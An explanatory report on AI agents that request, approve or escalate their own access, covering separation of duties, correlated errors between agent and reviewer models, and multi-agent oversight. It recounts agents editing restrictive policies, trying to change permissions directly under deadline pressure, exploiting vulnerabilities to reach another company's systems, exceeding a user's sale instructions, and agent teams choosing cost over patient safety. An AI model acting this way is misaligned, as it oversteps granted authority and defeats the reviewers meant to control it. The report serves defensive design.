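# Accountability when AI agents request and approve their own access

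## How an AI agent gets access to a system

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions in other computer systems to complete a task. For example, a program that logs in to a supplier's site, downloads an invoice and enters it in the company's accounts is an agent, but a chatbot that only explains how to read the invoice is not. An agent needs access to every system it acts in. Organisations have long had procedures for deciding who gets access, but they designed them for requests from people or from programs with a fixed job. Agents now request additional permissions partway through a task, and some organisations let a model decide whether to grant them.

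Agents are already common. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports on a January 2026 survey of 228 IT and security professionals by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. The survey found that 67% of the respondents' organisations used agents to automate tasks and only 15% kept agents out of their live systems. Aembit, which sells access management for agents, sponsored the survey, so its findings about gaps in access management deserve some caution.

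Computer security distinguishes authentication, which establishes who is acting, from authorisation, which determines what that actor may do. A valid login completes only authentication. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of recent research, defines authority as the full range of resources someone may reach and effects they may produce, and a permission as one specific allowed operation. In the survey's terms, a grant gives an agent part of a user's authority under stated conditions. An approval is an explicit confirmation, from the user or a designated reviewer, that allows a sensitive operation or widens the grant. The agent's principal is the person or organisation from whom its authority comes.

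### One request from start to finish

Suppose a company runs a billing agent to answer questions about spending. A finance manager asks the agent for last month's cloud bill, the charge for the computers and storage that the company rents over the internet. The agent has no read access to the billing records, so it files an access request. The model that decides these requests grants the agent an administrator role, when a read-only role would have been enough. The agent fetches the bill. It then finds that backups of a customer database make up a large part of the cost and switches them off, although nobody had mentioned the backups.

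The sequence behind this runs through identity, credential, permission, request, approval, enforcement, use and expiry. A model can have a hand in every step.

An identity is a directory entry that lets systems tell one actor from another, and an administrator normally creates it. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and five other cyber security agencies, points out that some agents create sub-agents to handle parts of a task. When an agent does this, a model's decision adds a new actor to the system.

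The agent proves its identity with a credential, such as a password, a cryptographic certificate or a token. An API key, the fixed string of characters that many online services issue to programs, proves very little because it works for anyone who holds it. Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) explain this in the agency's August 2026 post *Back to the Future*. They also warn that an agent pursuing a goal may find an abandoned credential and use it to gain further access. One answer is to keep credentials out of the model's reach. In MiniScope, one of the research systems that Zhou and Zhang describe, an intermediary holds the reusable credentials and passes on the agent's requests.

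Permissions attach to the identity, and companies usually bundle them into roles. A billing-viewer role might allow its holder only to read invoices, while an administrator role might allow changes to almost any setting. People used to write the rules behind these roles, but a model can now draft them. A system called ShieldAgent, for example, extracts rules from an organisation's policy documents. Such rules depend on accurate translation, since a restriction that was clear in the policy document may be lost when it is converted into a check that a computer can run.

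The billing agent's identity carried no permission to read the bill, so the agent had to request access. The manager had named only an outcome, so the agent's model had to turn it into a particular level of access to a particular resource, a step people may overlook. In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority*, Vivek Vuppala, who builds AI products for businesses, describes a workflow that looks up the exact resource, checks that the person is allowed to request it and shows the person what the agent will submit. The person's confirmation then covers only that request. An approver has to guess what level of access a request for "access to billing" means, but not when the request is to read one invoice within the next hour.

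The approver may be a person, a fixed rule or a model, and many designs mix them. Janus, another system in Zhou and Zhang's survey, applies a user's standing rules first and hands whatever they do not approve to a permission assistant, which can consult the user. El Helou and colleagues issue tokens whose permissions depend on how closely their meaning matches the task. It is easy to see how the billing agent's request could go wrong at this point. An administrator role does let its holder read bills, so a reviewer that checks only whether the role is enough for the task will find no fault with it. The reviewer also has to ask whether the role is more than enough. (Whether such a grant counts as self-approval, in which the requester decides its own request, depends on who controls the reviewing model.)

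A grant has no effect until a system enforces it. Each time the billing agent sends a command to the cloud provider, the provider's software checks the command against the permissions on the agent's identity and allows or refuses it. Vuppala describes a test that shows why this check matters. A tester mentioned to an assistant, whose job was to file access requests, that a dashboard's owner was out and the deadline was the next day. Within seconds, the assistant skipped the request and tried to change the permission directly, though nobody had attacked it or told it to do so. Vuppala recommends that the application recognise when the caller is an agent and refuse the change, whatever prompted the attempt.

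Some enforcement systems also use models. One of them, Task Shield, tests whether each action contributes to the user's task, but Zhou and Zhang call this a criterion of relevance, which doesn't give the agent authority to act. When a system checks permissions matters as much as what it tests. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe systems that check permissions once, at start-up, and keep relying on that first "allow" after circumstances have changed.

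Once an agent has access, it chooses its operations as it gathers information, whereas a conventional program follows a path its programmers laid down. Two routes to the same goal may use quite different resources. Zhou and Zhang conclude that finishing the task does not show that the agent stayed within its authority. The billing agent, for example, delivered the bill but had no authority to make the backup change, because the manager had delegated only the fetching of a bill. The cloud provider's software was correct to allow the change, because the administrator role included permission for it.

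The last step is expiry. Microsoft's advice on agent identity recommends giving each agent a minimal everyday role, with extra permissions that lapse when the work that needed them is complete. It also warns that temporary access with no expiry mechanism becomes permanent in practice. If the company relies on the agent to report that the work is complete, a model also determines when access ends. Often, access has no expiry at all. In a survey of 1,000 security and engineering staff at large US firms, conducted by the password-manager company 1Password in the early summer of 2026, 40% of the developers gave agents persistent access to systems and secrets, according to Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* (2026). Expiry dates also don't help much if nobody monitors them. One network administrator blamed a major outage on an agent with an expired credential, and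 said that tracing the cause took very long because the company kept almost no audit trail for non-human accounts.

### Three ways of holding access

An agent may act under a user's login, a service account that it shares with other software, or its own identity. This choice affects what the agent can access and largely determines what an investigator can find out later.

The quickest way to give an agent access is to let it use an employee's login. The finance manager signs in, and the agent works inside that session and can do whatever the manager can do. Agents that run on an employee's own computer often work this way. If the billing agent had used the finance manager's login, the cloud provider's log would show that the manager switched off the backups. A NIST paper objects that this undermines non-repudiation, the assurance that a party cannot credibly deny an action done in its name.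 The manager could truthfully deny switching off the backups but would have trouble proving that the agent did it.

A service account belongs to a piece of software or a team. When several agents and scripts share one, the log records only that the account changed a setting, not which of them made the change. Vuppala, in Biometric Update, describes the same problem with approvals. If an agent grants access through a shared administrator account, the grant looks legitimate, but nothing records who wanted it or whether anyone approved it. Sharing also makes it harder to stop a misbehaving agent, because the company can't cut off one user of a shared secret without replacing the secret for all of them.

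An agent with its own identity has its own identifier, credentials and permissions, which the company links to the person or system that operates the agent. The log can then record, for example, that a billing agent changed a setting while acting for the finance manager. An existing standard, OAuth Token Exchange, lets an application receive both identities in a single call. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend this arrangement, with separate cryptographic keys for each agent. Microsoft would also give each agent a written purpose and a named owner, the person or team accountable for it.

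Most organisations have not settled on one method. In Baron's figures, 52% used an application or workload identity, which belongs to a running program and may not be unique to one agent. Another 43% used shared service accounts, 36% gave agents dedicated identities and 31% let agents act under a person's identity. The figures total more than 100% because many organisations use several methods. Only 32% said they could very clearly tell an agent's actions from a person's, yet 69% agreed, most of them only "somewhat", that they could trace an agent's action back to whoever or whatever triggered it. These two results are hard to reconcile, and being only somewhat confident of tracing an action is a weak basis for an investigation.

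Giving the billing agent its own identity would not have prevented the company's mistake. The log would have been accurate, but the agent would still have been an administrator. An identity does not prove that somebody entitled to authorise an action did so, and the technical standards for proving this remain unsettled. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft paper from the same US standards institute, lists open questions for the industry, including how an agent might prove its authority to perform a specific action and how to tie what the agent did back to a human authorisation.

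### Accountability, responsibility, blame and liability

Once someone notices that the backups are off, people at the company will want to know who is responsible. They may mean several different things by "responsible".

Much of the research on AI relies on the political scientist Mark Bovens's 2007 definition of accountability as "a relationship between an actor and a forum", which *No One to Blame* (2026) applies to AI agents. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can question the actor and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. According to *Designing Accountable Systems* (2021), the forum must be able to challenge both the adequacy of the information it receives and the legitimacy of the conduct. A company that gives its auditor a log but takes no questions has therefore not yet been held to account.

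A forum can be a court, a supervisor or an auditor (*Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI*, 2024). It can also include outsiders. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) argues that people harmed by blameworthy action almost always gain the standing to demand an explanation. If the customer database failed while its backups were off, the customers would have that standing.

In 1Password's survey, 5% of respondents held the agent itself accountable for harm, but for now an agent cannot meet the last part of Bovens's definition, which is that the actor can be sanctioned. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applies a similar test and finds that too much of today's AI fails it, because people cannot question the system, discuss its answers with it or sanction it. Although the billing agent might well explain fluently why it switched off the backups, sanctioning it is harder.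 Shutting the agent down would protect the company, but it is difficult to say what the agent would suffer. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) notes that existing work mostly treats AI systems as objects of accountability, which people track and constrain, and proposes research into agents that could give and demand accounts themselves.

Causal responsibility is much looser and applies to many parties. The agent caused the change to the backups. So did the model that granted the role, the engineer who set that model up as approver, and the finance manager, because none of it would have happened without the manager's question. Blame is the narrower judgement that someone did wrong or took less care than they should have. The manager is a cause but deserves no blame for asking to see a bill. The engineer may deserve some, depending on what they knew about the model's reliability. An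 engineer who had tested the model well might have to explain the decision to an auditor at length, and so be fully accountable, without deserving any blame.

Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or bear a penalty. It can fall on the company as a whole, in some areas of law even when no individual was at fault. "Responsibility" is also commonly used for duties that an organisation assigns in advance, such as an engineer's duty to keep the backups running. An organisation can assign those duties before it deploys an agent, but Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) reports that 15% of respondents to the Cloud Security Alliance's survey were unsure who was responsible when an agent did something unintended.

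At the billing agent's company, every system worked as configured. The agent held a valid role, the role allowed the change, and the manager has the bill. This leaves open who authorised the change to the backups, who is accountable for it, and how anyone would know.

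## What counts as an agent approving its own access

Self-approval happens when the party that requests access, or something it controls, decides the request. In the billing example, the agent asked for access and a model granted it an administrator role. This was self-approval only if the agent controlled that model.

An agent that changes a setting so that it can open a file has requested and granted a permission in one step, even if it never submitted a form. The permission must be new. An agent that misuses a permission it already holds may do a great deal of harm, but it has not approved its own access. The approval must also come from a person, rule or model that the organisation has put in a position to give it, because an agent that gains access without such approval has broken in.

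Control is harder to define, because every requester has some influence over its approver, even if it only explains why it needs access. One workable definition is that an agent controls its approver if it can edit the rule the approver applies, write the approver's instructions, or replace an approver that refuses. An agent that gives a reviewer a persuasive reason, even a false one, has influenced the decision but not made it. This distinction is less clear when an approver accepts every reason it receives, because the agent can then get access just by asking.

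### Which arrangements meet the definition

The clearest case is a single agent with both the right to request access and the right to approve it. Suppose the company lets the billing agent file access requests and, to save time, also lets it approve requests from the finance department's software, which includes the billing agent. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) presents a mathematical model of how agents' permissions combine. Under this model, an agent that can approve its own access is a separation-of-duties concern, because one party can carry out steps that the organisation meant to divide. The model covers only permissions, so the concern applies even if the agent has never approved anything. Holding both rights makes self-approval possible, but it happens only when the agent uses both on the same request.

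An agent with no right to approve requests can still get its own request approved if it can edit the policy that would refuse it. A fixed rule still decides the request, but the agent has changed the rule so that it grants the access. This meets the definition if software enforces the policy. Editing a policy document that no system reads does not change the agent's permissions.

When one agent approves another's request for access, whether this counts as self-approval depends on who instructs the approving agent. If the security team runs the approving agent and sets its rules, the approver is separate. If the requesting agent created the approving agent as a sub-agent and told it what to approve, the requesting agent has approved its own request through an intermediary. The log would show two identities in both cases, so checking that the requester and approver have different names would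 not detect the self-approval.

A grant is not self-approval just because a model reviewer, a separate AI model, decided the request in place of a person. Muse, the personal assistant Meta launched in September 2026, has such a reviewer. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), a second agent named Sentinel runs on the same cloud computer as Muse but is separated from it at the system level, and nothing Muse does reaches the internet unless Sentinel approves it. Sentinel also asks the user for permission when needed. Meta built both agents, which is a reason to ask how independent the review is, but Muse would be approving its own actions only if it could change how Sentinel decides, not merely if Sentinel made many mistakes.

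News coverage often blurs the difference between an agent that decides its own requests and a product in which a second model checks each action. SiliconANGLE's March 2026 roundup, *AI agents are about to overtake cybersecurity*, carries a headline saying that a new mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, allows it "to choose its own permissions". A reader can't tell from the headline which of the two Anthropic built.

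Standing approval, which a person gives once to cover later actions, also falls outside the definition. For example, Anthropic lets users of its Claude assistant set each kind of action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block". A user might always allow Claude to read a calendar but require approval for each invitation it sends. Claude then has permission to read the calendar and doesn't need to request it. From outside, this can look like self-approval because nobody approves the action when it happens.

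Standing approval can turn into self-approval if the person's words are vague and the agent decides what they cover. Suppose the finance manager had given standing approval for "routine billing work", and the agent had classified switching off the backups as routine. If the system then unlocked whatever the agent called routine, the agent would have made the decision instead of the manager. A standing approval to read invoices leaves the agent much less room for interpretation.

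### Inherited permissions, confused deputies and break-ins

An agent that works under an employee's login inherits that employee's permissions. PYMNTS's *CrowdStrike Lets Security Teams Kill Rogue AI Agents* gives the example of an agent that pays a supplier twice through a real login, so security tools register an authorised user doing an authorised task. The double payment is a serious error, but the agent did not approve its own access, because it neither requested nor gained any permission. The same article cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey of 418 IT and security professionals, in which only 11% said they automatically blocked an agent that acted outside its job. Another 38% said they waited for a person to approve the action, and 24% said they only logged it.

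Elia Zaitsev, chief technology officer of the security company CrowdStrike, told VentureBeat (2026) that an agent acting for a person should never have more privileges than that person. An agent that follows this rule can still approve its own access. If the finance manager also approves billing access, an agent using the manager's login can file a request and then approve it as the manager. Vivek Vuppala, the product builder whose test agent appeared earlier, warns in Biometric Update that a confirmation means nothing if the agent can click its own approve button. For riskier requests, Vuppala wants a confirmation that the agent cannot produce, such as a fingerprint or a tap on a security device.

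A confused deputy is a trusted program that someone steers into using its permissions for the wrong party. The name comes from computer architect Norm Hardy's 1988 article *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The deputy in the story was a compiler, a program that translates a programmer's code into a form the computer can run. According to a University of Texas at Austin lecture on the case, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, the compiler could write to the system's billing file because it had to record how much computing time each user consumed. Ordinary users could not write to that file, but they could tell the compiler where to save a report on their code. A user who named the billing file caused the compiler to overwrite it. The operating system allowed this because it checked whether the compiler had permission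 to write to the file and found that it did.

The compiler had authority from both the user and the system, and it used the system's authority for the user's purpose. Nobody approved a request for new access. The compiler already had the permission it used, and the user got the effect without getting the permission. An AI agent can be a more dangerous deputy if its rights include changing other people's access, because whoever steers it may gain lasting access. Techdirt's *Whoops* (June 2026) relayed hackers' claims that they had taken over prominent Instagram accounts by asking Meta's support chatbot to change the email addresses on them. If the claims are true, the chatbot approved access for outsiders who did not control it. That would be a bad decision by a separate approver rather than self-approval, and it calls for a different remedy.

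An agent breaks in when it gets past a check without a decision from anyone entitled to make one. Mint reports that during an internal test OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, the company's models exploited software vulnerabilities to reach systems belonging to the AI company Hugging Face. No approver of any kind had let them in. A harder case is an agent that finds an administrator's password and uses it to grant itself a role. The system's record looks like an ordinary grant by the administrator, but this is still a break-in because the administrator did not make the decision and the organisation never gave the agent the right to make it.

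All of these can end with an agent doing something nobody wanted, but they differ from self-approval in who made the decision. "Privilege escalation", the usual security term, means that an account gains more privileges than anyone intended or authorised. The term can describe self-approval as well as many break-ins, so if an incident report uses only this term, readers can't tell whether anyone approved the extra privileges, or who did.

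### Gatekeeping and composition

So far the question has been whether one agent controls one approver. But companies increasingly run many agents that pass work to each other. Parisel argues that checking each agent's permissions separately is then not enough, and introduces two ideas to explain why.

Gatekeeping means an agent has no access to a resource itself but can approve or enable access for another. A review of who can read the customer database would miss such an agent, even though its decisions determine who can read the database. Composition means an agent's reach includes what other agents can do, if it can influence them. Parisel defines an agent's effective autonomy as its own permitted actions plus those of every agent it can influence, directly or through others.

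Suppose the billing company runs these three agents, and the billing agent wants to read the customer database:

| Agent | What it can do | What it can approve |
|---|---|---|
| Billing agent | Read invoices, write access requests | Nothing |
| Triage agent | Read requests, write recommendations | Nothing |
| Access agent | Read recommendations | Other agents' access to the customer database |

The billing agent writes that it needs the database to explain a charge. The triage agent shortens this to "needed for month-end accounts, low risk", and the access agent approves the request based on this recommendation. The billing agent can now read the database, though no agent has approved its own request. The billing agent doesn't control the access agent either, since it only gave a reason for its request.

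The billing agent can influence the triage agent through the request, and the access agent through the recommendation. Its effective autonomy therefore includes writing the request, writing the recommendation and approving access to the database. A single agent with all those rights would obviously be able to approve its own access, but here the company has divided them among three agents. Together, the three agents asked for a permission that none of them held, supplied the evidence for it and granted it, with nobody outside the group taking part.

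Whether to treat the group as one party depends on how independent its members are of each other. A company whose employees ask their managers for access also approves its own requests, in a sense, but nobody finds that alarming, because a manager usually has duties that give them a reason to refuse and can check a claim with someone other than the person who made it. The access agent in the example has only the triage agent's summary, which came from the billing agent's own words. If it also checked the accounting calendar and found that month-end was two weeks away, it would have grounds for refusal that the billing agent hadn't supplied, and the case for treating the group as one party would be much weaker.

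Parisel uses the term decision manipulation for this pattern, in which an agent can influence another agent that can approve its access. In the reverse pattern, authorisation composition, the approving agent can influence what the other agent does with its access. For example, if the access agent could send tasks to the billing agent, it could give the billing agent access to the database and then ask it for the contents, without having access itself.

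Composition can also extend an agent's reach without any access request. VentureBeat describes a company where 100 agents shared a channel on Slack, a workplace messaging service. One agent posted about a defect it had found in some code, and another, Agent 12, fixed it. No person had approved the handover, and the team found out afterwards. If Agent 12 already had permission to change the code, nobody approved any new access, but the first agent still brought about a change that it may have had no right to make itself.

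Parisel's model does not treat every influence as important. It counts one only when the two agents' permissions span enough of the organisation. For agents that meet through a shared resource, it takes the resources that the first can write and the second can read, finds the pair that lie furthest apart, and computes

distance = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

where F is a sensitivity multiplier between 1 and 2, and D is the depth in the company's hierarchy of the smallest unit that contains both resources. Parisel works through a requesting agent that writes the evidence a deciding agent reads. The requester can also write a finance report, and the decider can also read an engineering policy. The smallest unit containing both is Operations, one level below the top, so D is 1. With F at 1.75, the distance is 1.75 × 1/8, or 0.21875. This exactly equals the threshold that Parisel chose for the example, so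 the model flags the pair, although each agent's own permissions look modest.

The formula can miss self-approval when the requester and approver are in the same department. If the decider loses its right to read the engineering policy, the longest remaining distance is between two parts of the finance department. That distance is 1.75 × 1/32, or about 0.055, which is well below the threshold, so the flag disappears. Yet the requester still writes the evidence on which the decider acts. Parisel leaves such short-distance interactions to ordinary access controls. A company that relied on the model at this threshold would need another way to find requesters and approvers in the same department.

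A flag is also only a reason to investigate. Parisel presents the model as a way to screen permissions before anything happens, and a possible path of influence does not prove that one agent ever steered another.

### The definition applied to three cases

George Kurtz, CrowdStrike's chief executive, gave a keynote at a security conference in San Francisco on 24 March 2026 (RSAC, 2026). According to VentureBeat, he described a case in which a chief executive's agent at a Fortune 50 company was trying to fix a problem, lacked the permission it needed and removed the restriction itself. Every identity check passed, and the company discovered the change by accident. In SiliconANGLE's account, however, the agent had received the company's security policy as input and soon changed the text so that the limits no longer blocked it.

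In VentureBeat's version, the agent changed a policy that denied it a permission, which meets the definition if the agent's account had the right to edit the policy. That right may have been an ordinary permission inherited from the chief executive the agent worked for. SiliconANGLE's version is harder to classify, because the agent received a policy to read and produced a new text, which may not have changed what any system enforces.

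The evidence for either version is thin. Neither outlet names the company, and a machine-written review, Conference Intel's *The Crash Test is Over* (2026), describes the anecdotes as accounts Kurtz heard from customers at Davos. CrowdStrike also sells software that monitors agents. Afifi-Sabet, in *Quote of the day by CrowdStrike CEO George Kurtz*, cautions that companies like CrowdStrike have been quick to take up stories of AI going rogue, though misconfiguration or human error is often part of the cause. Kurtz's story illustrates well how self-approval could happen, but it is weak evidence of how often it does.

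Vuppala's case is a first-hand account of a test. The assistant was meant to file an access request but tried to change a dashboard's permissions itself. The access was for a person, so the assistant was not approving its own access. But it was working for that person. If the change had gone through under a right the assistant really held, the requesting side would have decided its own request through the assistant. Nobody had told the assistant to do this, which matters a good deal for blame but doesn't change who would have made the decision.

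It is less clear whether the attempt succeeded, because Vuppala reports only that the agent tried. Vuppala then retells the episode with a hypothetical employee, Emily, and in that version the application refuses the change. If the agent's attempt was also refused, it did not approve its own access. In the design that Vuppala recommends, the agent's connection can only check who has access. A separate service makes the changes, using a credential that the agent never receives, and acts only on an approval recorded in the access system.

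In late September 2026, Matt Robb, a consumer technology reviewer in Toronto, let Meta's assistant Muse sell a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. According to an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *He let Meta's AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026), Muse accepted an offer and gave the buyer Robb's home address. The buyer arrived late at night, and Muse sent an automatic message from Robb's account saying he was there. Robb knew nothing about it.

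Robb later went through the records with Meta's staff and found that he had chosen "Allow Always" when Muse offered him one-time or permanent permission to message buyers, according to SMARTmania's *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu* (2026). The messages followed a template that included the pickup address he had entered. Robb had still expected Muse to ask him before accepting a particular offer. Meta found no breach of his privacy settings and, according to Mint, said it would make the permission prompt clearer.

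Sending the address was therefore not self-approval. Robb had given a standing approval that covered it, however poorly he understood it. Accepting the offer is harder to classify. The software may treat an acceptance as one more message to a buyer, but Robb saw it as a sale and thought he had kept that decision for himself. Muse may well have exceeded its authority, but it used a permission it already had. If Meta's description of the system is accurate, Sentinel must also have let the messages through, so a separate reviewer did not make up for a permission that was broader than Robb realised.

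For another item, Muse suggested to a buyer that Robb would take $100 less than the minimum he had set, and Meta acknowledged the error. The agent disobeyed an instruction but again gained no access.

The parties agree on what Robb clicked. The Los Angeles Times article also covers a second dispute over Muse, in which the user and Meta disagree about what the user approved. Jason Aten, a columnist for Inc. Magazine, reported that Muse had watched notifications on his Mac, including messages, without his permission. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesperson, replied that a user has to switch on two separate settings before Muse can do this, and Aten denies having granted those permissions. If Aten did switch them on, Muse was using a standing approval. If not, either something else granted the access or Muse got it without a grant. A dated record of who changed the two settings would be strong evidence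 of which happened.

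## Why a second party should approve, and what makes it independent

The objection to self-approval comes from the principle of separation of duties. It means that no single party may carry out every step of a sensitive transaction. Accountants used it against theft long before computers existed. For example, a clerk who receives customers' cheques should not also be able to write off unpaid debts, because the clerk could steal a cheque and then cancel the debt it was meant to pay. If a colleague controls the write-offs, the debt stays on the customer's account, and someone eventually asks about it.

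Banks apply the same idea to individual payments and call it maker-checker. One employee, the maker, enters a transfer, and the bank does not send it until another employee, the checker, confirms it. This guards against fraud and honest mistakes, such as typing an extra zero.

### Separation of duties in computer security

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder listed this idea as a design principle, "separation of privilege", in their 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. They argued that a lock that needs two keys is safer than a lock that needs one, because different people, organisations or programs can hold the keys, and then no single accident or deception can open it. Since a program can hold a key, the principle doesn't require the second approver to be a person.

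David Clark and David Wilson made separation of duties central to commercial security in 1987, in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*. They observed that military systems mostly guarded against disclosure, whereas businesses worried more about fraud and error in their records. They split a purchase into ordering the goods, recording the delivery, recording the invoice and authorising the payment, with a different person for each step. They acknowledged that employees can get around this by colluding, and suggested picking people for each task at random so would-be colluders cannot count on working together.

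Control AC-5 in SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, requires an organisation to identify which duties to keep separate and to set access permissions that support the separation. The control refers to the duties of individuals, so an organisation has to decide for itself whether two agents with different names but the same operator count as two individuals.

Static separation prevents anyone from holding two conflicting permissions at all. Under a static rule, the company in the billing example could never let its billing agent approve the finance department's access requests, because the agent also files some of them. Dynamic separation lets one party hold both permissions but not use both on the same transaction. The billing agent could then approve other programs' requests, and the software would refuse only when the agent tried to approve its own. (The standard for role-based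 access control uses "dynamic" more narrowly, for a rule that stops a user from activating two conflicting roles in one session. That rule alone would not stop someone from filing a request in one session and approving it in the next.)

An auditor can check static separation from a list of permissions. Dynamic separation also depends on knowing who really made each request, which is difficult when an agent can file one through a sub-agent.

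### Why independence matters more than the number of approvers

The argument for a second approver has three premises:

1. Any one party may make a mistake or cheat.
2. A second party stops a bad request only if it doesn't fail on that same request.
3. Parties that fail for the same reasons tend to fail on the same requests.

A second approver protects an organisation only to the extent that the approver's failures have different causes from the requester's. More approvers with the same weakness add very little protection.

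A formula from probability theory shows how much this matters. Let p be the chance that a requester asks for more access than a task needs, q the chance that the approver would accept too much access for that task, and r the correlation between the two failures. The chance that both fail is

pq + r√(p(1−p)q(1−q))

If the failures are independent, r is 0 and only pq remains. With p = 0.02 and q = 0.10, both fail on 0.2% of requests. If r is 0.3, they both fail on about 1.5%. The table gives the results for 10,000 requests, 200 of which ask for too much:

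| Correlation (r) | Excessive requests approved | Share of excessive requests stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 90% |
| 0.1 | 62 | 69% |
| 0.3 | 146 | 27% |
| 0.43 | 200 | 0% |

With these values of p and q, the correlation cannot exceed about 0.43, because the two parties can't fail together more often than the requester fails. At that maximum, the approver accepts every excessive request, even though it would still judge 90% of all tasks correctly.

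Even a correlation of 0.3 removes most of the benefit of having an approver. Halving the approver's error rate to 5% while r stays at 0.3 would reduce the 146 bad approvals to about 102. Keeping the error rate at 10% and lowering r to 0.1 would reduce them to 62, so in this example the company gains more by making the approver's errors less correlated with the requester's than by halving the error rate.

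Independence isn't enough by itself, because an approver that accepts everything is uncorrelated with the requester but useless. More approvers can also help if they are independent of each other. A third approver with the same 10% error rate and fully independent failures would cut the 20 bad approvals in the top row to 2, while one that always agreed with the second would leave them at 20.

The formula also describes error better than it describes cheating. A dishonest requester who knows which requests the approver accepts too readily can deliberately raise the correlation by choosing those requests. Clark and Wilson's random selection makes this harder, because the requester doesn't know in advance who will decide.

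### What independence means for AI models

Suppose the billing agent and its reviewer run on copies of the same model. If that model has learned that administrators usually handle billing, the agent will request an administrator role and the reviewer will treat the request as normal. Research from 2025 and 2026 suggests that using a reviewer from a different vendor helps less than one might expect.

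Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared answers from more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing among the three wrong options. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. This weakens the case for pairing the two best models on the market. These figures aren't enough to calculate r, because they cover only the questions that both models got wrong and leave out how often that happened.

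The same researchers had models grade other models' answers, which is closer to what an approver does. The graders gave too much credit to models less accurate than themselves, because a grader accepts a wrong answer if it would have made the same mistake itself.

They also simulated a job market in which each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. If 20 firms chose at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, around 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably a poor fit, but the 20 models clearly amounted to far fewer than 20 independent opinions.

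*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an even higher average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which forecast the answers to 568 yes-or-no questions. Some of this correlation comes from measuring error as the forecast minus the outcome. On this measure, two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors because they faced the same outcomes. The 0.77 is therefore not a value for r in the formula either, but it does suggest that buying from three vendors does not provide three separate judgements.

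Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, distinguished several kinds of reviewer independence. A reviewer has context independence if it hasn't seen the conversation that produced the work, and model independence if it is a different model. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Two reviews by fresh sessions of Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by another vendor's model found 56.7%.

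The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by OpenAI's GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than from mixing vendors. A lightweight model from Google, also a different vendor, scored no higher than Claude. Song also could not confirm that all the records of Claude's own reviews were unedited model output, and excluded one run for that reason.

GitHub, the code-hosting company, got a smaller gain with newer models. According to Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026), a model from OpenAI and one from Anthropic together caught 66.2% of critical bugs in GitHub's test, against 61.3% for the best single-model setup with the same budget. How a company combines the reviews also matters. GitHub's cheapest service uses four reviewers and publishes a comment only when enough of them raise the same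 issue. This cuts false alarms, but a bug that only one reviewer spots can go unreported. For access requests, a company could let any single refusal stop the grant, though this would cause more delay.

Different models can still make the same mistake if they have the same instructions. If a company tells two models to approve any role that is sufficient for the task, both will approve the administrator role. Relying on the same information can also lead to shared mistakes. In the earlier example of three agents, the access agent read only a summary of the billing agent's own claims, so a better model would have had the same problem. An approver needs to know what the task is, but it should learn this from the finance manager or the ticket system, not only from the requester.

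Shared ownership is harder to test. If a team runs both the agent and its reviewer, and its managers judge it by how quickly the agent finishes its work, the team has a reason to make the reviewer lenient. It can also replace a reviewer that refuses requests too often. Buying the reviewer from another vendor doesn't change this if the same team configures it.

### When agents leave the checking to others

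The formula treats p and q as fixed, but adding an approver may raise p, because a requester may take less care when it expects someone else to check. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in teams of AI agents.

The researchers gave the same job either to one agent or to a team of nine, with a manager and eight programmers all running on the same model. In one test, the agents had to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so no software could meet both targets, and the agents had to choose between safety and savings. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times on each of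 five Anthropic models.

The teams chose savings much more often. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the teams' software caught about 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and at most about 5 for the remaining two.

To find out why, the researchers had another model read the transcripts. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished software on real data, to notice that it harmed patients, and to try to fix it when they did notice. Some agents passed the problem to a colleague or treated it as outside their assigned part. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, as when bystanders don't help in an emergency because others are present. Across the five models, a single agent's software caught 24 points more cases than a team's, but the difference shrank to 4 points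 once the researchers controlled for testing, noticing and fixing.

The researchers then added reviewers who had to approve each programmer's work before it counted as finished. In some teams every programmer had a dedicated reviewer, in others the programmers reviewed each other, and in others the manager reviewed everything. None of these arrangements reliably closed the gap, even when the researchers told the reviewers to look for safety problems in the whole system. The most reliable remedy was to make one programmer the safety lead, with authority to change any file, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work.

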